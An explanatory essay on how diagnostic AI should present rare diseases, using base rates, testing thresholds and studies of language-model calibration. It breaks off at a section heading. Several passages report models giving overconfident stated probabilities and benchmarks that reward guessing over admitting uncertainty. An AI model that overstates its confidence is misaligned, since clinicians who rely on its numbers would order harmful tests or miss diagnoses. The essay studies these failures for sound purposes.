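# How diagnostic AI should present rare diagnoses without causing unnecessary tests

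## Rare diseases, missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results and suggests diseases that could explain them. Part of its appeal is that it can check every patient against all of the more than 6,000 recognized rare diseases, which is more than any physician can keep in mind. But a rare disease is usually the wrong diagnosis, even when the symptoms fit. Suggesting one may end years of searching for one patient but send many others for unnecessary blood tests, scans and biopsies. The balance between these benefits and harms depends largely on how probable the software makes the disease look and how close that is to the true probability.

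### A woman with headaches and a racing heart

Soltani, Pourian and Davani (2016), in *Does this patient have Pheochromocytoma?*, describe a 35-year-old woman who had recurrent spells of headache, dizziness and sweating for six months, with palpitations and chest discomfort. Her blood pressure and heart rate were high during the spells, but her physical examination was normal between episodes.

Most people with complaints like these have something common, such as migraine, panic attacks or ordinary high blood pressure. A few have a pheochromocytoma, a tumor that releases adrenaline and related hormones and usually grows in the adrenal gland. It can be fatal if untreated, but surgery cures more than 90% of patients. It is so rare that most doctors see one case in their career, according to an estimate cited by Soltani and colleagues. In a 50-year Mayo Clinic autopsy series, 75% of the people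 with the tumor had died undiagnosed, although they had had symptoms.

A physician who sees this woman draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain her findings, then asks questions, examines her and orders tests to shorten the list. *Why Doctors Test Too Much* (Nautilus, 2025), an essay by a pediatrician, describes this process for a toddler who had been tired for two weeks. The most likely explanation was that she had been staying up late over the holidays. She also drank a lot of milk, which raises the risk of anemia, so the doctor ordered an anemia test. Hypothyroidism ran in the family, but she had no other symptoms of it and the doctor thought it unlikely. The doctor still added a thyroid test "just in case", to spare her a second blood draw.

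An underactive thyroid was an unlikely diagnosis in that girl, meaning that she had a low probability of having it, but it is not a rare disease. A disease is rare when few people in a population have it, and the threshold is set by law. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* (Batista, Valente and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as 50 people in 100,000 in the European Union and 200,000 people nationwide, or about 60 in 100,000, in the United States. A rare disease can still be a likely diagnosis. For example, the child of a parent with hereditary hemorrhagic telangiectasia, an inherited disorder of the blood vessels, has about an even chance of having it too. In the woman with the spells, the tumor is both rare and unlikely, but only its low probability in her case bears on whether she should have a test.

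### How long rare diseases go undiagnosed

*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent survey, a European one with answers from 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 countries, covering 1,675 rare diseases. The average time from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was only nine months. A quarter waited more than five years, so the long search that patient groups call the diagnostic odyssey is the experience of a large minority. Very little of the delay came from patients putting off a visit, since they saw a professional after about five months on average and the diagnosis took another 4.3 years. About 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey also includes symptoms that doctors neglected or put down to psychological causes.

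People who join patient organizations and answer their surveys may have had a harder time getting diagnosed than most patients. But *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, which covers 7,909 patients in southern Italy, reports similar results, with a mean delay of 3.4 years and 46% of patients waiting longer than the one-year goal set by an international research consortium. Delays vary widely between diseases. Batista and colleagues found mean delays of 25.7 years for hereditary hemorrhagic telangiectasia and 1.2 years for Gaucher disease, a metabolic disorder, but they excluded studies with delays under a year.

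In the European survey, 90% of patients who got a genetic test despite their doctors' hesitancy had a genetic disease. This is not a strong argument for testing more, because Faye and colleagues analyzed only people with a confirmed rare disease. The figure leaves out everyone who pressed for the test and had no rare disease, so it cannot show how often such tests lead to a diagnosis.

### How often doctors miss a diagnosis

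The problem of missed diagnoses extends beyond rare diseases. In the OECD working paper *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety*, Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues (2025) estimate that up to 15% of diagnoses are wrong, delayed or inaccurate. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 adults in five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 (15%), 43 of whom came to some harm. They counted an error wherever clinicians had missed an opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. Identifying these errors takes judgment. The two reviewers, working separately, agreed on an error in only 18 cases, and most of the others emerged from discussion.

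In 40 of the 52 patients, the clinicians had not considered the right diagnosis or had considered it late, an error that a program listing possible diseases could help prevent. In 31, they had not ordered a needed test or had ordered it late. Infections and cardiovascular disease made up more than half of the missed diseases, and most of the diseases were not exotic. A program that adds rare diseases to the list would therefore have helped with only some of these errors, and might have drawn attention away from the others.

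Emergency departments show lower rates under a narrower definition. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) examined about 303,000 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions and counted the patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the previous nine days. After they subtracted the visits expected by chance, the rate was 3.2% overall and 15.6% for spinal abscess, the least common of the ten. They cite earlier efforts to catch spinal abscesses that increased testing without making diagnosis more accurate.

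### How much testing is unnecessary

Overtesting means ordering tests whose expected harm and cost exceed their expected benefit to the patient. Medical records don't show this directly, so researchers use substitute measures, and their estimates depend on which one they choose. Slawomirski and colleagues cite a survey of opinion in which American physicians judged a quarter of diagnostic tests unnecessary, and a systematic review that compared practice with guidelines and found a median of about 30% of tests performed were unnecessary. When researchers instead count the share of patients with a given complaint who got an unnecessary test, the typical figure is nearer 11%. Overtesting was most common in scans for simple back pain and routine tests before surgery, which have little to do with the search for rare diseases.

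*The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, a 2013 meta-analysis, separates overutilization (tests ordered but not indicated) from underutilization (tests indicated but not ordered). *An Automated Clinical Laboratory Decision Support System for Test Utilization* gives the rates as 20.6% for overutilization and 44.8% for underutilization. The two rates are based on different sets of tests, those ordered and those indicated, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the underutilization rate is a reason not to count every avoided test as a gain.

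A negative result does not mean a test was unnecessary. *Impact of early headache neuroimaging on time to malignant brain tumor diagnosis* reports that doctors must scan 303 people with a first headache to find one malignant tumor. Whether that is too many depends on how much early discovery helps the person with the tumor and how much scanning harms the other 302. The testing threshold is the probability of disease at which the expected benefit and harm are equal, and below it a test does more harm than good.

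### How software brings up a rare disease

Suppose the woman's physician types her symptoms into a diagnosis generator, software that turns a patient's findings into a list of possible diagnoses, and the list includes pheochromocytoma. She could get a similar list at home by asking a general chatbot. People with rare diseases have reason to try this, since respondents in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* had seen an average of 7.3 professionals before getting the correct diagnosis. In both cases, someone has asked a question and can weigh the answer, and much depends on the hedging, the words or numbers the software uses to express its uncertainty.

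A program that scans medical records might detect a patient's repeated admissions with high blood pressure and show the physician an unrequested alert during a visit about something else. Because it does this for every patient whose record matches, even a small error rate produces many false alerts. People who have seen many useless alerts tend to ignore later ones, a problem called alert fatigue.

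AI agents ask questions, choose tests, read the results and decide what to do next, with a human approving each step or only the outcome. Before a test, there may be no one to notice that a 1% chance is small, so if the agent gives the tumor too much weight, the patient has the blood test.

### From a base rate to a probability

The same arithmetic applies to all of these tools, starting with the base rate, which is how common a disease is among the kind of patients being seen. If a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of them, the probability that a patient has it before anyone knows more about them, called the pretest probability, is 0.1%.

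Next come the findings. A likelihood ratio states how many times more often a finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. If 60% of patients with the disease have a certain kind of spell, and 6% of the others do, the ratio is 10. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 60 of those have the spells. Of the 99,900 without the disease, 5,994 have them too. So the probability of disease in someone with the spells is 60 out of 6,054, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line, using odds in place of probabilities:

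*odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio*

The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The finding makes the disease about ten times as likely, but it is still very unlikely. People commit base-rate neglect when they judge by how well the symptoms fit the disease and give too little weight to the starting odds.

Suppose 1,000 patients who have the spells are tested, and 10 of them have the disease. The test is positive in 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 95% of people without it (its specificity).

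| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Negative test | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test finds nine of the ten cases but also produces about 50 false positives. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 9 out of 59, or about 15%. This is also the post-test probability for a patient with a positive result, who now faces further tests and any harm they cause. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.1%, the same as before the patient was asked about spells.

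The base rate depends heavily on who walks in. *Pheochromocytoma–Paraganglioma Syndrome* puts the prevalence of pheochromocytoma and its close relatives at under 0.05% in the general population and 0.2 to 0.6% among people with high blood pressure. Among people in whom a scan has turned up an adrenal mass by chance (an incidental finding, one made by a test done for another reason), Soltani and colleagues give about 4%. Here are those groups with the likelihood ratio and the test from the example:

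| Patients | Base rate | With the spells | With the spells and a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.05% | 0.5% | 8% |
| The example | 0.1% | 1% | 15% |
| High blood pressure | 0.4% | 4% | 42% |
| Chance adrenal mass | 4% | 29% | 88% |

A diagnostic program trained on base rates from a specialist clinic will overestimate the probability of a rare disease many times over when used in general practice, even if its information about the symptoms is correct.

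Measured likelihood ratios are less certain than the round figure of 10. For headache, sweating and palpitations together, one French study of 2,585 people with high blood pressure found a ratio of 14.6, but only 11 of them had the tumor. Soltani and colleagues pooled the evidence and got 6.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 183. Even ignoring that interval, the woman's probability of having the tumor ranges from 0.6%, using the lower estimate and a base rate of 0.1%, to 13%, using the higher estimate and a base rate of 1%, the top of the range they quote for people with high blood pressure.

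The blood test for the tumor performs much as the example predicts. In *Determinants of false-positive plasma free metanephrines and methoxytyramine*, Knigge, Potthoff and colleagues (2026) expect false positives to outnumber true ones at least sixfold, because fewer than 1% of the people tested have the disease. Of their 460 patients without the tumor, 7% tested positive, including 5 of the 22 who were taking drugs that block the reuptake of noradrenaline, such as several antidepressants. Multiplying one likelihood ratio by the next assumes that the test is wrong no more often in patients with the spells than in anyone else. If some of those patients take such a drug for panic attacks, the assumption fails and a positive result is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

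Whether a program's probabilities can be believed depends on their calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. Of the diagnoses to which it gives 1%, about 1 in 100 should prove correct. A program that gave 1% to each of the 1,000 patients with spells would be well calibrated, since 10 of them have the disease. If it gave each of them 10%, a physician who trusted it would expect 100 cases. But a program can be well calibrated without being useful. One that ignored symptoms and gave every patient in the clinic 0.1%, the disease's frequency there, would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the woman with the spells.

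## When an unlikely diagnosis justifies a test

A physician who accepts that the woman with the spells has about a 1% chance of a pheochromocytoma still has to decide whether to order the blood test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) compares how patients fare on average if doctors test them with how they fare if doctors neither test nor treat them. The testing threshold is the probability of disease at which patients fare equally well either way.

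### Deriving the testing threshold

Suppose a doctor treats every patient who tests positive and no one else. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, *R* the harm of treating a patient who doesn't, and *t* the harm of the test itself, including its cost and inconvenience. The benefit and harms must be in the same unit, such as days of healthy life.

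Patients benefit from the test only if they have the disease and test positive. They make up a share *p* × sensitivity of everyone tested, and each gains *B*. Patients who test positive without having the disease make up a share (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate, and each loses *R*. Everyone loses *t*. The average result per patient is therefore:

*gain from testing = p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × false-positive rate × R − t*

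Leaving the patient alone counts as zero. Setting the gain to zero as well and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*testing threshold = (false-positive rate × R + t) / (false-positive rate × R + sensitivity × B)*

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives the same formula and notes that the philosopher Charles Peirce valued tornado forecasts in much the same way in 1884. A rescaled version, called net benefit, is now a common measure of diagnostic software.

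For many rare diseases, a positive result leads to more tests before any treatment, so *R* must include the average harm of everything that follows a false positive. A doctor should treat without testing when the probability of disease is above a second, higher limit, the test-treatment threshold, but an unlikely diagnosis is rarely that probable.

### Why 1% can be enough or too little

The test in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If *R* is 50 days, *t* is one day, and treatment gives a patient with the disease 1,000 days of healthy life, the threshold is 3.5 / 902.5, or about 0.4%. A patient with a 1% chance of disease is above it and should have the test. If treatment gives only 100 days, the threshold is 3.5 / 92.5, or about 3.8%, and the same patient should not have it.

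A group of 1,000 such patients loses about 2,500 days to the 50 or so false positives and another 1,000 days to the tests. The better treatment gives the nine patients whose disease is found a total of 9,000 days, for a net gain of about 5,500 days across the group. The weaker treatment gives them 900 days, for a net loss of about 2,600.

A more harmful test also raises the threshold:

| Harm of the test | Threshold if treatment gives 1,000 days | Threshold if treatment gives 100 days |
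|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 10 days | 1.4% | 13.5% |

So no single probability can serve as the cutoff for testing, and how precisely a doctor must estimate the probability also depends on the benefit of treatment. The evidence on the woman's symptoms put her chance of having the tumor between 0.6% and 13%. If treatment is worth 1,000 days, the blood test is justified throughout that range. The benefit is probably large, since the tumor can kill and surgery usually cures it. If treatment were worth only 100 days, the threshold would be 3.8%, which is inside the range, so the doctor would need a better estimate.

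Published testing thresholds for common emergencies are low. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* gives 1.8% for a blood clot in the lungs, and *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* gives 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Even for the same disease and test, the threshold depends on how sick the patient is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives thresholds from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The testing threshold was 8.2% for a hospital patient in stable condition and 0.08% for an unstable one.

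A program that recommends tests or referrals has to weigh these harms, even if nobody has told it how. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in separate queries, for a recommendation. From the answers, they inferred how many unnecessary referrals each model treated as equal to one missed emergency. This number varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. They also reanalyzed an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which had recognized only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 1.5 times as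 many emergencies.

Different values can't be the whole explanation, because the extra emergencies were caught without extra false alarms. If the model had only been too reluctant to refer patients, catching more emergencies should also have produced more false alarms. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service's decisions may not have followed any consistent weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms.

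Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on questions where some errors are worse than others. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more accurately than the older GPT-5 but scored lower overall, because it answered more of the questions it should have declined.

A rule for when to stop testing can also contain a judgment about harm. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), a language model simulates the possible results of each test and picks the test expected to shift its probability estimate most for the cost. It stops when no further result would move the estimate across 50% and change its prediction. A 50% cutoff makes sense if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. The woman's blood test can raise her probability only to about 15%, so this rule, applied strictly, would skip the test no matter how much treatment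 could help her.

### Naming a disease, asking a question and ordering a test

When a diagnosis generator lists pheochromocytoma, the physician can respond by asking another question, repeating part of the examination or ordering a test. These steps differ greatly in expense and risk, but a tool can easily obscure the difference, for instance by printing a recommended test beside every disease on its list. In an AI agent, all three steps may be part of one automatic process. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a setup that partly separates them. The agent can ask about the patient's history and examination or order tests, and the evaluation adds up the price of the tests to discourage indiscriminate scans and biopsies. Price is only a rough stand-in for *t*, though, since it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm a test can do.

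A free question can be worth asking even when the probability of disease is far below the testing threshold, because a "yes" leads only to a test and a "no" usually ends the matter without harm. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 patients have the disease. If treating a case gains 1,000 days, the testing threshold is 0.4%, well above these patients' 0.1% probability of disease. Testing them all would find 90 cases but produce about 5,000 false positives, for a net loss of about 260,000 days. If the doctor first asks about the spells and tests only the 6,054 people who have them, the test finds 54 cases with about 300 false positives, for a net gain of about 33,000 days.

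The question is worth asking down to a probability of about 0.04%, a tenth of the testing threshold, because a "yes" makes the disease about ten times as likely. Below that, even a patient who says yes is too unlikely to have the disease to need the test, so the answer cannot change what the doctor does. Asking first misses the 36 patients who have the disease without the spells and whom the blood test would have found.

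Böttcher and Felder show that the same logic applies to the order of any two tests when a doctor will act only if both are positive. The order does not affect the final diagnosis, but it changes how many people go on to the second test, so it is better to start with a test that is cheap, harmless and rarely positive. As with multiplying likelihood ratios, the calculation assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated.

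Emergency doctors use this approach for blood clots in the lungs. The usual first test is a blood test called D-dimer, and a positive result leads to a CT scan. Below a probability of 1.8%, the scan's expected harm outweighs its benefit, so doctors should not order the blood test. The PERC rule is a checklist of eight criteria, such as age under 50, a pulse below 100, no swelling in one leg and no earlier clot, that doctors can check with only questions and a bedside examination. Among patients whom doctors already considered low-risk and who met all eight criteria, 1.4% had a clot. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%, so the true figure could be above or below the 1.8% threshold.

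Doctors do not always rely on a free alternative to testing. *Pulmonary Embolism Testing Among Emergency Department Patients* reports that many patients at an academic hospital who met all the criteria were still tested, and some went straight to a scan. The tests found a clot in 1.6% of these patients, compared with 6.3% of those who did not meet the criteria.

Doctors do not have time to ask about every rare disease, so the questions most worth asking are those whose answers could move a disease's probability across its testing threshold.

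### When to wait

If the common causes of a symptom usually clear up by themselves, waiting can help show who needs a test. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 1% chance of a disease whose testing threshold is 3.8%. After a month, all ten patients with the disease still have symptoms, but only 20% of the other 990 do. The probability of disease among those who are still unwell is now 10 out of 208, or 4.8%, so the test is worth doing, and four fifths of the patients without the disease have avoided it. This works only if a month's delay does little to reduce the benefit of treatment, so it would be a bad strategy for a suspected spinal abscess. Waiting would also be less useful for the woman with the spells, because she has already had them for six months.

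van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions*, tried this in a randomized trial of 498 Dutch patients with unexplained complaints such as tiredness or abdominal trouble. Some family doctors were to order blood tests at once and others to wait four weeks. The first group tested 210 of 229 patients at the first visit, while those told to wait tested 40 of 269 then and only six more when patients came back. But only 52 patients in the whole trial returned, and the doctors had left out anyone whose complaints alarmed them. The trial shows that waiting reduces testing, and is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Koch, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *Ordering blood tests for patients with unexplained fatigue in general practice*, were similarly cautious, concluding that their data "do not refute" the advice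 to postpone testing.

A doctor who decides to wait before testing for an unlikely but serious disease should also tell the patient what symptoms to watch for and when to return. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions*, an analysis of malpractice claims against family doctors, describes patients who had not always heard which symptoms should bring them back, and this contributed to late or missed diagnoses.

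### Limits of the calculation

The formula's inputs are often inexact. Lessler, Isserman and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, calculated an average threshold of 1.4% for blood clots in the lungs, compared with 1.8% in the earlier calculation. The five inputs that affected the threshold most included the risk of major bleeding from blood thinners, the risk of cancer from a CT scan and the death rate from untreated clots. There was little evidence on any of the five for low-risk patients. The difference between the two thresholds matters for patients who meet the PERC criteria, because their risk is clearly below 1.8% but right at 1.4%.

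For most rare diseases, the evidence is likely to be even thinner. But a doctor may not need an exact figure. In the example with a 1% chance of disease, the test is worth doing if treatment gives more than about 390 days of healthy life. Judging whether a treatment gives more than that is easier than estimating its exact benefit.

The formula can also count the same harm twice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that this happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one. The event is then counted in both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment. They propose treating the underlying disease as certain and asking how high the risk of the event must be before treatment is worthwhile.

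People also disagree about how to weigh the outcomes. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the treatment threshold. Doctors often act as if their thresholds were much higher than the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for starting tuberculosis treatment was a probability of around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In one of the studies, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Better data on tuberculosis won't settle whether that feeling is a bias to correct or a value to respect, because that is a moral question.

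Many patients want tests even when the disease is unlikely. Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016), in *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, asked 3,469 people in British waiting rooms to imagine having symptoms that might mean cancer. When told the risk was 1%, 87% chose the test, and 89% did when told it was 10%. But Venning, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, described symptoms to 3,013 people without giving the risk of cancer. For symptoms that carried a risk of about 1%, most chose a later review without a test. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the Australian one also mentioned waiting times and fees, but the contrast suggests that some of the demand for tests comes from being told a numerical risk of cancer.

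A diagnosis can matter even when there is no treatment. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* takes the usual medical view that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. Yet in the British survey, about 90% of people wanted the test for pancreatic cancer after reading that early detection does not necessarily improve survival. For someone with a rare disease, a diagnosis can end years of searching and help relatives understand their own risk. The formula can account for this if *B* includes the value of knowing. It should then also count the distress of false positives and the false reassurance when someone who is ill tests negative.

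### Dangerous diseases that must not be missed

The formula supports a habit medical students learn early, considering improbable diseases that kill quickly and respond well to treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. There is a good argument for software that always names such diseases, because reading one more name takes a few seconds and a physician cannot ask about a disease that has not come to mind. Failing to think of a disease was a common problem in the Swiss hospital study.

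The argument weakens if every diagnosis named leads to a test. The Ottawa SAH Rule is a checklist for subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain that can cause a sudden severe headache, and it misses very few cases. But *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department*, a systematic review, estimates that strict use of the rule would send 76% of patients without a bleed for further investigation. At the average prevalence of 5% in the studies reviewed, 50 of every 1,000 patients would have a hemorrhage and about 720 would be investigated unnecessarily. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* (Roy, Moumneh and colleagues, 2023) reports that after CT became widely available, scans for blood clots in the lungs increased greatly and diagnoses moderately, but outcomes did not notably improve and complications from blood thinners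 increased.

A long list of dangerous diseases makes this worse, because their combined probability can make testing look more worthwhile than it is. Suppose a program names ten diseases, each with a probability of 0.1% and a treatment worth 1,000 days. The patient has about a 1% chance of having one of them, as in the case where the test was worth doing, but looking for them takes ten tests instead of one. Among 1,000 such patients, the tests would still find nine of the ten cases, but with about 500 false positives instead of 50, and the harm would far exceed the benefit. If the doctor first asked one question about each disease, as informative as the one about the spells, there would be only about 30 false positives, but the tests would find only five of the ten cases.

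## How a model ranks rare diseases and estimates their probability

A physician needs an estimate of a disease's probability to decide whether to test for it. Many diagnosis generators now use a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can rank ten diseases and give each a percentage, but both the ranking and the percentages come from patterns in text. They may differ greatly from the share of similar patients who have each disease.

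### Rank, token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes a differential diagnosis one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token based on the case description and what it has already written. It then picks one, usually one of the most probable. For the woman with the spells, it might write panic disorder, then migraine, then pheochromocytoma.

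A tumor ranked third in a model's list of diagnoses could have a probability of 20% or 0.1%. The list may not even be in order of probability. Physicians sometimes put the most dangerous disease first, and a model trained on their writing may do the same.

Researchers can also examine the token probabilities behind the list. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each candidate diagnosis, by summing their logarithms, and rescales the results to total 100%. This shows which candidate the model gives the highest probability at that point in its answer. But any disease missing from the list gets 0%, and the probability it should have had is spread across the listed candidates.

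Token probabilities also depend on wording. Suppose a model gives "pheochromocytoma" a probability of 35%, "panic disorder" 30% and "anxiety attacks" 20%. Pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor, ranks first, even though the other two terms describe roughly the same common complaint and have a combined probability of 50%.

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it was for a small language model to predict each proposed diagnosis from the text of 392 published case reports. Correct diagnoses were easier to predict, with a median score of 43 compared with 133 for incorrect ones. But a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored better than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about two times in three, and the method did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above its strongest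 competitor.

Associations in text can be enough to answer many exam questions. Pu (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a simple program that counts how often diseases and findings appear together in the kind of text used to train language models. The program combines these counts with a simplified form of Bayes' rule, and it roughly matched a language model on diagnosis questions. Such counts can point to the right exam answer, but they don't show how many patients have a disease. Medical writers, for example, discuss the tumor pheochromocytoma far more often than doctors see it.

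A model can also state its confidence as a number or in words such as "unlikely". This statement is also generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities. According to research reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), stated confidence is often too high, and tests that mark answers only as right or wrong reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Asking a model to divide 100% among the possible answers improved calibration on several sets of questions but worsened it on others. In a differential diagnosis, this method would also inflate the probability of every listed disease unless the list included "something else".

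Putting a probability into words introduces another error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to phrases like "unlikely". A model might therefore call a disease "unlikely" when a physician with the same estimate would choose a less dismissive word.

Even well-calibrated confidence in an exam answer is different from a pretest probability. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model on medical questions but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and the best calibrated. But the question writers decided how many of the patients would have rare diseases, so a model could be right about 90% of the exam answers it was 90% sure of and still greatly overestimate the probability of rare diseases in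 a clinic.

### How the estimates compare with real patients

*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024), an early test on hospital records, compared three ways to get a probability from a language model. Of the 660 patients, 43% had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% heart failure. For each disease, the researchers used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", asked the model for a percentage, and fed the model's internal representation of the record into a conventional classifier trained on these patients. The two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, are long outdated.

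The token probabilities and the stated percentages were no better than chance at distinguishing patients with a disease from patients without it. The token method always gave an estimate between 32.3% and 33.7%, which was about 10 percentage points too low for sepsis and 22 too high for heart failure. Because the estimates barely varied, their calibration was bound to get worse as the disease became less common. For a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, the same estimate would be more than 300 times too high.

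The stated percentages were erratic. Llama's figures for heart failure were off by an average of 77 percentage points when the record left out the patient's sex, but by only one point when sex was included. The model may have achieved the smaller error by giving almost everyone about 11%, since these percentages generally didn't distinguish sick patients from well ones, much as the program in the earlier example gave every patient in the clinic 0.1%.

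The classifier did better because it had learned from the outcomes of real patients. This advantage has persisted in later work. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, conventional models trained on hospital records outperformed GPT models, even when researchers gave the GPT models examples of similar patients. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 100%. After researchers adjusted these probabilities to match observed outcomes, they were about as good as those from the best conventional methods.

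A model that diagnoses more accurately doesn't necessarily estimate probabilities better. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1 model named the exact or a very close diagnosis for 65.8% of emergency patients from the information available at triage, while two physicians did so for 54.4% and 48.1%. The study also tested o1-preview on five primary care cases with reference probabilities from the scientific literature. Its estimates before and after testing were about as good as those of the older GPT-4, and clearly better only for a cardiac stress test.

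Some models estimate probabilities well. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a model on a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model's probabilities had calibration slopes of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is ideal. But the complication was common, affecting about 30% of the patients, judging by the study's other figures. An error of five percentage points matters little at that rate, but if a disease's probability is 1%, the same error could raise the estimate to 6%, enough to justify a test even with the higher threshold of 3.8% in the earlier example.

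Evidence on probabilities around 1% is scarce, partly because collecting it takes so many patients. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' estimates of the probability of diabetes with frequencies in a health survey, using only combinations of characteristics shared by at least 100 respondents. A group of 100 may be large enough for diabetes, but for a disease with a probability of 1%, it would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such groups would contain none.

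### Whether models use base rates

A more indirect approach is to tell a model where a case comes from and see whether its answers change. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. The correct disease was among the three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model that the cases came from a quiz in which rare diseases were more likely than usual, and fell to 59.9% when they told it that the patient was in a primary care clinic.

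In one case of pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, the model suggested the much more common pelvic inflammatory disease until the researchers told it that the case came from a quiz. A model should shift toward common diseases when told that the patient is in primary care. Fukushima and colleagues treat the lower score in the primary care version as a loss of performance, which is right only if the goal is to solve a quiz. The model's answers moved in the right direction, but the experiment can't show whether they moved far enough, because the researchers didn't ask for probabilities.

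Other evidence suggests that models can have the frequencies wrong. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers had GPT-4 invent patients with heart and circulatory diseases. It made 90% of the heart failure patients male, when the real figure is about 50%, and overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions (93%). GPT-4o overrepresented men in 73% of the conditions.

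Models can wrongly favor either rare or common diseases. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates base-rate neglect with a model that chooses breast cancer for a young woman with a mobile lump, although a benign fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) describe models that recognized clues to a rare disease but still preferred a common one. Their study used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare inflammation of cartilage.

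DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the rare disease rose from 32% with only the initial information to 71% with the examination and test results. Some of the early errors may have been reasonable guesses, since a patient with only vague symptoms usually has a common condition. But half of the test cases had the rare disease, so those guesses lowered the score.

### Why test cases reward rare diagnoses

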